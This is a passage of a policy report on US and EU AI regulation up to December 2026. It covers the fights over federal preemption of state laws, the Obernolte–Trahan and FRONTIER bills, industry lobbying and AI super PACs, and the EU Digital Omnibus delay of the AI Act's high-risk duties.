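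Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The court did not rule, because on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice when AI is used. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

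The administration can claim some credit for this clear reversal, but the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun. Polis had signed the original law with reservations, and businesses in the state had been asking for changes all along. In August 2025, months before Trump's order, legislators postponed the law to June 2026.

Federal officials kept attacking Colorado's old AI law after the state had replaced it. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the main target no longer existed. EPIC said the commission had no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is an agency's reading of the law, which judges need not follow.

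The administration also backed xAI in a less sympathetic case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued in July, arguing that the ban violated freedom of speech, and that the Justice Department filed in its support. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed to sue. The judge found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state but did not consider whether the ban was constitutional, according to the case tracker AI Challenge Watch (*X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

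### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

The most serious attempt at preemption was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. Obernolte, a Republican from California, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had favoured more oversight of AI, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, had persuaded her to act.

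Obernolte accepted federal duties for AI companies, and Trahan accepted preemption of state laws. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would be established in law and get $100 million a year and the power to write binding rules. In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, though they could still regulate how people used AI.

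Reports conflicted on which state laws the draft would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a document from Trahan's office that said the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave such laws in place.

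Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, thought courts would read the clause broadly. In the 2012 pork case, the Supreme Court looked at what California's law did rather than what it was called. If judges took the same approach to AI, they would strike down any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trained its model. That could include a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps rules on how chatbots talk to children, since developers shape that behaviour during training.

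On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans and 104 Democrats, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

The sponsors responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: outside audits, incident reports and the publication of information about catastrophic risks. Laws protecting minors and rules on the use of AI would survive. A comparison with the two best-known state laws shows that the federal duties became stronger.

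| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | Frontier developers with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly; the very largest developers also face continuous assessment |
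| Power to halt a model | No | No | Yes, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The spending test would cover a company that has raised billions but sells little, while SB 53 does not. The power to halt a model goes far beyond anything in Biden's order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full one. The company could challenge the order in a hearing, where the government would have to justify it. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. That limit matters because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a new model, without any procedure designed for the purpose.

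### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption have a good argument that the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for everyone, because a developer can't train fifty versions of an AI model. People in Ohio could end up subject to rules made by California legislators they can't vote for. The costs of following several laws also fall hardest on small companies. These concerns have grown, with legislators introducing AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Obernolte and Trahan added in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI also "don't stop at state lines."

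There is also a safety argument for federal law. Bullock thinks powerful AI may soon require serious regulation that only the federal government has the expertise and authority to carry out, and that the government needs years of practice first. Illinois's audits show the difficulty of regulating at the state level. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and the state has no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones.

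The argument that companies face a patchwork of state laws is weakest for the laws that the FRONTIER Act would preempt. California, New York and Illinois have almost identical transparency rules, which fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. State laws differ much more on hiring, chatbots and faked images, and the bill would leave most of those differences in place. Its main benefit would therefore be a capable federal regulator rather than a uniform national market, although it would also keep the three states' transparency rules from diverging.

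Opponents of preemption mostly point to Congress's record on AI. States have used their long-standing power to protect their residents' health and safety, while Congress has not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn the existing floor of state protection into "a federal ceiling". A ceiling would prevent states from adding stricter rules to the federal ones, as a floor allows. This is risky when the technology changes quickly, because a state could not respond to a new danger even if Congress failed to.

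For this reason Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The largest loss would be the laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more powerful. This objection was very strong against the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in exchange, but it is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace three similar state laws with a stronger federal one.

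### Where things stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which was waiting in House committees, will lapse when the session ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had found members more willing to regulate AI but progress slow. After the midterm elections, Democrats will control the House from January. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would leave in place any state law more protective than the bill. That should please most critics, but it would remove most of what Obernolte gained from the compromise. Judges might also struggle to decide which of two laws is more protective.

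The xAI appeal over Minnesota's ban was pending, and the court dispute over Colorado's original law had become largely moot. SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act was weeks from taking effect.

### Why Republicans broke with the White House

In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former Trump press secretary, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Several had state AI laws to defend. That same month, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed the law that included a ban on abusive AI systems. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would later have threatened that ban.

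Opponents objected partly to losing power, since few governors want Washington to take away a subject they already regulate. They also distrusted large technology companies. Blackburn said the moratorium could let those companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech, and he also wanted Florida to be able to limit the strain data centres put on its water and electricity.

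Supporters of the moratorium had warned that fifty sets of state rules would make the US lose the AI race to China. Republicans could agree that the race was important and still reject this argument, because it is hard to see how a law about children's chatbots or singers' voices would help China win. The White House accepted part of this objection in December 2025, when Trump asked for preemption of state AI laws but exempted child protection.

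The argument that the US had to compete with China had been more effective against proposals for new federal rules, which politicians could block by doing nothing. To support preemption, governors and senators had to give up laws that their states had passed and their voters liked. In July 2025, too few Republican senators were willing to do that, even though their party controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency.

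## Industry lobbying and campaign money in the United States

The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, when a record number of people lobbied the federal government about AI. That vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry money alone changed American policy. But federal officials also gave AI companies much of what they asked for that year, and OpenAI, for one, had asked for nearly the opposite in 2023.

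### How OpenAI's position changed

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI systems, as O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (2023). He proposed a federal agency that would license and audit the most capable models and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards.

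In May 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified again, at Ted Cruz's hearing on winning the AI race. This time he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025), and he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four urged a hands-off approach, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

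OpenAI's position on regulation changed gradually. When it opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, it still supported Biden's executive order and asked for a single federal framework. By March 2025 it wanted companies to work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and it has stayed close to that position since. In June 2026 Altman asked Congress to pay for government tests of AI models but not to make approval compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

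Altman may have changed his mind about the risks, or he may have called for licensing in 2023 because he thought Congress was unlikely to require it. Trump promised in late 2023 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and OpenAI was still citing the order with approval the following summer. The timing suggests that the company's public position followed that of the politicians.

### What companies asked for in the Action Plan

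The White House received 8,755 comments on its planned AI Action Plan, according to Mintz (2025). Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the respondents, along with universities, think tanks, civil-liberties groups and a news publishers' association.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies receive protection from liability and an exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047, if they let the government test their models. These companies would also receive classified information about threats and an easier route to government contracts. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute".

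Much of the case against state AI laws was about China. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills and argued that such laws would help Chinese competitors, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. This argument has some force for an open-weight model like DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can run without dealing with its maker. It is less convincing as a reason to drop safety rules altogether, since Congress could write federal ones instead.

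Google's submission largely matched OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). Both companies wanted freedom to train models on copyrighted material, relief from state laws and looser export rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued in January for tighter limits on chip exports to China. His position on exports is compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI mainly wanted to sell more to countries other than China, but the two differ in emphasis.

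The table sets OpenAI's main requests, and Amodei's, beside what the administration did.

| Request | What the administration did in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal tests, perhaps through a remade safety institute | Renamed the institute CAISI and kept its tests voluntary | Adopted |
| Checks on foreign models for backdoors | Gave CAISI the task in June; the plan added checks for Communist Party talking points | Adopted |
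| Faster construction of data centres and power supply | Proposed lighter environmental review, quicker permits and federal land | Adopted |
| Faster use of AI by government | Encouraged it in the plan | Adopted |
| Exemption from state laws for companies that take part in testing | Proposed less federal money for states with restrictive laws, but no exemption | Partly adopted |
| A revised diffusion rule, with three tiers of countries but no caps on chips | Dropped the whole rule | Partly adopted |
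| Tighter limits on chips for China (Amodei) | Required licences for Nvidia's H20 and proposed location checks, but later allowed sales of the stronger H200 | Partly adopted |
| Protection for training on copyrighted material | Left it out of the plan | Not adopted |

Some of the matches between OpenAI's requests and the administration's policy are weak evidence that the company's letter had influence. Trump already supported building data centres, having announced the Stargate project in January. OpenAI also knew what the administration wanted, and may have chosen requests that officials were likely to grant. Its submission began by quoting Trump's January order on American dominance in AI.

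Of the policies that match industry proposals, the creation of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) most suggests industry influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and assigned it to check foreign models for backdoors less than three months after OpenAI proposed both steps. But the House committee investigating DeepSeek had raised similar concerns in April, and respondents to the government's request for comment had agreed that officials could reuse their text without attribution, so nobody outside the government can easily trace where the idea came from.

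OpenAI's request to override state laws failed. It had acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could do this, and Congress refused. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office again in October, saying it was pleased that the plan recognised AI's importance to the country and asking for more help with electricity.

### Counting lobbyists and dollars

Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, searched lobbyists' reports to the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles and data centres. It found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists had reported work on these subjects in 2025 (Tanglis and O'Grady, *Generative Influence*, 2026).

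| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | −3% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | +5% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | +66% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | +40% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | +15% |

The count of AI lobbyists includes both those who worked on AI all year and those who mentioned it in one line of a form. The search also misses lobbyists for data centres who wrote something vaguer, such as "energy infrastructure".

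Many of the organizations that hired AI lobbyists were not AI companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce employed the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55, but Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each had about 30. Software companies accounted for fewer than a third of the lobbyists that corporate clients hired. Counting each lobbyist once per client, companies and their trade groups had 82% of the total, and unions, universities and campaign groups had the rest.

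Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases (Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both set new company records in the first quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI*, 2026). Issue One, a political reform group, reports that eight technology companies spent $71 million on lobbying, but that total covers every subject, including tax and trade.

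These figures can't be added together. Public Citizen's is a count of people, and the other two are dollar totals that could both include some of what Microsoft paid its lobbyists. Part of Issue One's total also has nothing to do with AI. $130 million is about 0.1% of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI companies in 2024. Because lobbying costs this industry relatively little, a large increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies expected a large reward.

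Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their counts can't establish this, because they don't record what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it. The timing is also partly evidence against it. The number of AI lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, when the White House was writing its first AI safety measures and senators were discussing licences. By 2025, when Trump was removing rules, growth had slowed to 15%. Companies may well have hired lobbyists because regulation threatened them, or because ChatGPT had made AI matter to every business. But lobbyists hired in response to the threat of regulation can still help to defeat it.

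### Information, access and jobs

Lobbyists can influence officials by supplying information, getting meetings, hiring people from government or sending people into it, and helping or threatening politicians in elections.

Information is probably the AI industry's greatest advantage, because companies know more than anyone else about their own models. Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain enough control over regulation to make it serve them. In one form, called information capture, companies submit more technical material than officials or opponents can check.

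*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in public comments to federal agencies. The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, choosing only those that had led to a published government response. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

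Businesses cited less evidence than almost everyone else. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while one from a university or a civil-society group had nine or ten. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the industry's own demand for "evidence-based policymaking".

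Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal arguments to the associations.

The study is good evidence against the idea that businesses overwhelm regulators with citations, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general. A company can tell an agency how its own model behaves without citing anything, and the agency may have no way to check. Casper and colleagues described a similar problem in their criticism of evidence-based AI policy. The researchers did not test whether comments changed any rule, and they could not see what companies said in private. They cite several studies of other industries that found businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited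 a comment, about two-thirds of the time they had not changed the binding text.

The industry's access to lawmakers is easier to document. Every witness at the May 2025 Senate hearing ran a technology company, while the 2023 hearings had also included prominent critics. In June 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called a meeting with Altman "very good, productive" and spoke of a "light touch" framework. But the meeting did not decide what other members would write, and a few weeks later the sponsors of the main federal bill proposed a power to halt dangerous models.

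People also move between government and industry. OpenAI hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves lead a coalition of data-centre companies and investors. Tanglis and O'Grady also note that a former head of the federal energy regulator runs a consulting firm that represents data-centre owners before the operator of the largest eastern power grid.

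David Sacks was a technology investor before Trump made him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In that job he helped lead the review of Biden-era AI policy and signed the Action Plan. In its submission, OpenAI suggested that the Commerce Department run the new testing scheme "in coordination with the AI Czar", meaning Sacks.

Sacks's appointment makes it hard to separate the effects of lobbying from those of a change of government. Investors had little need to persuade him because he already shared most of their views. His influence is partly an effect of the election, since Trump chose him, but Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump. Investors did not always get what they wanted. Sacks supported overriding state AI laws, but the Senate voted against it almost unanimously.

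### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 elections, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections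 (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure reported in headlines also includes $170 million in spending by the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

The AI groups spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City than on any other contest. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. The table shows that race and some of the closest ones in November.

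| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
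| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat is not a clear warning to politicians who want to regulate AI. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one in that race and still lost, and other outside groups spent at least another $16 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so in keeping Bores out of Congress, Leading the Future helped to nominate another supporter of regulation.

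Both networks then became much less active. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Annie Andrews had used the industry's support against her opponent, Graham, by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

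Candidates in safe seats may be grateful for money even if they would have won without it, and a group that supports many of them can advertise a high success rate. White found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI groups, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won.

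Fear of such spending could influence members of Congress even if the spending changed no election results, and counting winners would not detect that influence. If so, the threat is probably weaker now. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, White reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), although most of that money came from crypto. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

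The super PACs came too late to explain most of the federal reversals. By August 2025, Trump had already revoked Biden's order, the Commerce Department had dropped the diffusion rule, and the White House had published the Action Plan.

### Where lobbying probably mattered

The diffusion rule is the best federal example of successful lobbying. Chip companies had a clear financial interest in ending the rule and fought it openly. They succeeded, although OpenAI, the best-known AI company, had asked only for a revision. But officials also had their own diplomatic reasons for ending it.

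Lobbying probably also helped keep Congress from passing an AI law, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Opponents have many chances to stop a bill, and Congress often fails to pass laws even when no industry opposes them. The same obstacles worked against companies when they wanted Congress to override state laws, which it did not do.

At the state level, companies were more successful at shaping AI laws than at preventing them. After the veto of SB 1047, California and New York settled on requiring safety frameworks much like those the leading companies had already promised to publish. The similarity may reflect the companies' influence, or legislators may have copied existing practice because they knew companies could comply with it.

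The companies also disagreed. Anthropic paid for advocacy of stronger safeguards while OpenAI's president paid for a campaign against them, and Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China that Amodei wanted to withhold. Almost any decision would therefore have matched what some part of the industry wanted, so such a match is poor evidence of the industry's influence.

Companies had less success when voters were paying attention. Their clearest success was on a technical export rule that few people outside the business had heard of. Despite record industry spending, politicians voted against the companies on children's safety, state powers and data centres, where they expected voters to notice.

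## How the European Union came to delay parts of its AI Act

The European Union also withdrew or postponed some of its AI rules, but it moved more slowly than the United States and kept more of its rules. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would drop a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI. In July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 12 to 16 months. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on time.

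### The Draghi report

In September 2023, while negotiators were still working on the AI Act, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi for a report on Europe's economic future, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi had been prime minister of Italy and head of the European Central Bank. He presented the report on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force.

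Draghi worried mainly about slow productivity growth, which he linked to expensive energy, an ageing population and tougher foreign competition as well as regulation. American companies received 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%, according to *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) by the Italian news agency ANSA. ANSA considered Draghi's criticism of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, his most pointed. Legal Dive reported that he counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and argued that this burden favoured large companies, often from outside the EU. Andreessen and Horowitz had made a similar argument for American start-ups two months earlier.

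None of the AI Act's duties applied when Draghi wrote, so they can't have caused the funding gap, though the Act might still have discouraged investors who expected it to be expensive. His proposals were fairly modest. He wanted simpler privacy rules and an end to overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also lists the unclear overlaps among his concerns. He first called for a pause on the high-risk rules in September 2025, in a speech covered by PYMNTS's *Draghi Calls for Pause on Implementing EU’s AI Act* (2025).

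According to LexBlog, von der Leyen had already referred to the coming report in her political guidelines of July 2024, and later did so in her instructions to several new commissioners. The Commission's interest in cutting regulation, which it calls simplification, therefore began before Trump's election.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not compensate the people those companies harm. The Commission had proposed a second law for that purpose, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. People harmed by an AI system often can't prove what went wrong, because the evidence is inside the system. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme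 including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

The Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance spoke in Paris against excessive regulation. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the official reason was "no foreseeable agreement".

The timing made American pressure an obvious possible cause of the withdrawal. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission added the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of its annual work programme, which suggests a late decision. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the move a surprise. The Commission had also updated the proposal in July 2024 to match the finished AI Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed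 EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, so it had not given up on the directive before the American election.

But lawmakers had made no significant progress on the directive since 2022, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025), and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) judged its prospects poor even before the Paris summit. The Commission dropped 36 other proposals at the same time. The speech is also unlikely to have changed a work programme adopted the same day, though earlier American complaints could have. American pressure may have affected when the Commission dropped the directive, but the deadlock among member states is enough to explain why it did.

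This was a complete reversal, since the Commission offered no replacement. New EU rules on defective products cover some of the same harm. In 2024, Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the directive, worried about the overlap but thought the product rules left enough gaps to justify a separate law.

### The call to stop the clock

In June 2025, national governments began asking for a delay to the AI Act. Poland raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. That month the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

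On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies and associations publicly asked for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted to pause both the duties on general-purpose models, due a month later, and the high-risk duties, due in August 2026 (The Sun Malaysia, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*). The companies included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) also lists ASML, Philips and Siemens. According to Silicon Canals, the signatories belonged to a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI companies.

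The Commission refused a general pause "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The executives had complained, among other things, that a promised code of practice for general-purpose models had not appeared. The Commission published it a week later, on 10 July.

The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it explains apply to companies whether or not they sign. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, whose makers are to document how they assess and limit severe risks, much as California's SB 53 would require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

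The duties on general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025, apply to a much wider group than the rules on systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set the starting point at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a hundredth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

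### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, four months after refusing a general pause, the European Commission proposed delaying only the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was part of a larger package of changes to EU digital law. Officials said that the technical standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. They argued that applying the rules on time would cost companies and public bodies far more than expected.

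The length of the proposed delay depended on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for uses such as hiring and credit, and twelve for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Without that confirmation, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

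The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of the €200 billion AI investment programme von der Leyen had announced in Paris, so the savings could do little to close the gap Draghi described.

Commission officials had received more than 1,300 responses to several consultations and held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with interested parties. They did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies an important EU proposal. They said that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. The second reason is hard to accept, because a shorter delay was an obvious alternative, and Parliament and the Council later chose differently from the Commission on several points.

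Civil-society groups rejected the claim that the changes were technical. Shortly before the Commission published the package, 127 organisations, including trade unions, warned that it would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their warning was about the whole package, which also loosened privacy law, so it is too strong if applied only to the AI changes.

One proposed change to the AI Act shows what critics feared. A company that sells software for a sensitive field such as hiring may decide that its product is not high-risk, because the product does only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act requires the company to record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement, which it considered a disproportionate burden. Abolishing it would have made it harder for outsiders to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.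 The EU's data-protection authorities advised against the change in January 2026. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the registration form.

Negotiations failed once in April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amendment took just over seven months to adopt, compared with three years for the original Act. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

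### What changed and what did not

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the conditional delay with fixed dates, the latest the Commission had proposed. If standards had been ready on 1 December 2026, for example, the Commission's version would have applied the rules to hiring software from June 2027. Under the final version, employers and software makers have until December 2027 regardless of when standards are ready. They can plan with more certainty, but job applicants may wait longer for protection than the lack of standards requires.

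| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under machinery law, with similar requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
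| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same, but from 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| "Nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
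| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged; it also gained powers over more AI systems |

The delay will have some permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. The original Act contained the same exemption, but with a cut-off of August 2026. A company can now start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those sold to private employers have no such deadline.

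Parliament and the Council also made the law stricter in places. They added the ban on nudification apps, which resembles Minnesota's and was not in the Commission's proposal. It also covers general image generators if nude images made without consent are a foreseeable result and the maker lacks adequate safeguards.

Postponing duties that the EU had already adopted is a reversal, even though they are still due to apply. The amendment fixes some problems in the Act, for example by sparing companies two separate assessments of one product, but it also permanently weakens other parts, including the duty on staff knowledge. National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, and the table supports that warning. The amendment is a much smaller reversal than the withdrawal of the liability directive, which left nothing to enforce later.

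### Were late standards the real reason?

The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Technical standards translate that requirement into tests that engineers can run, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the requirement. Without standards, each company has to interpret the law itself and may get it wrong. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

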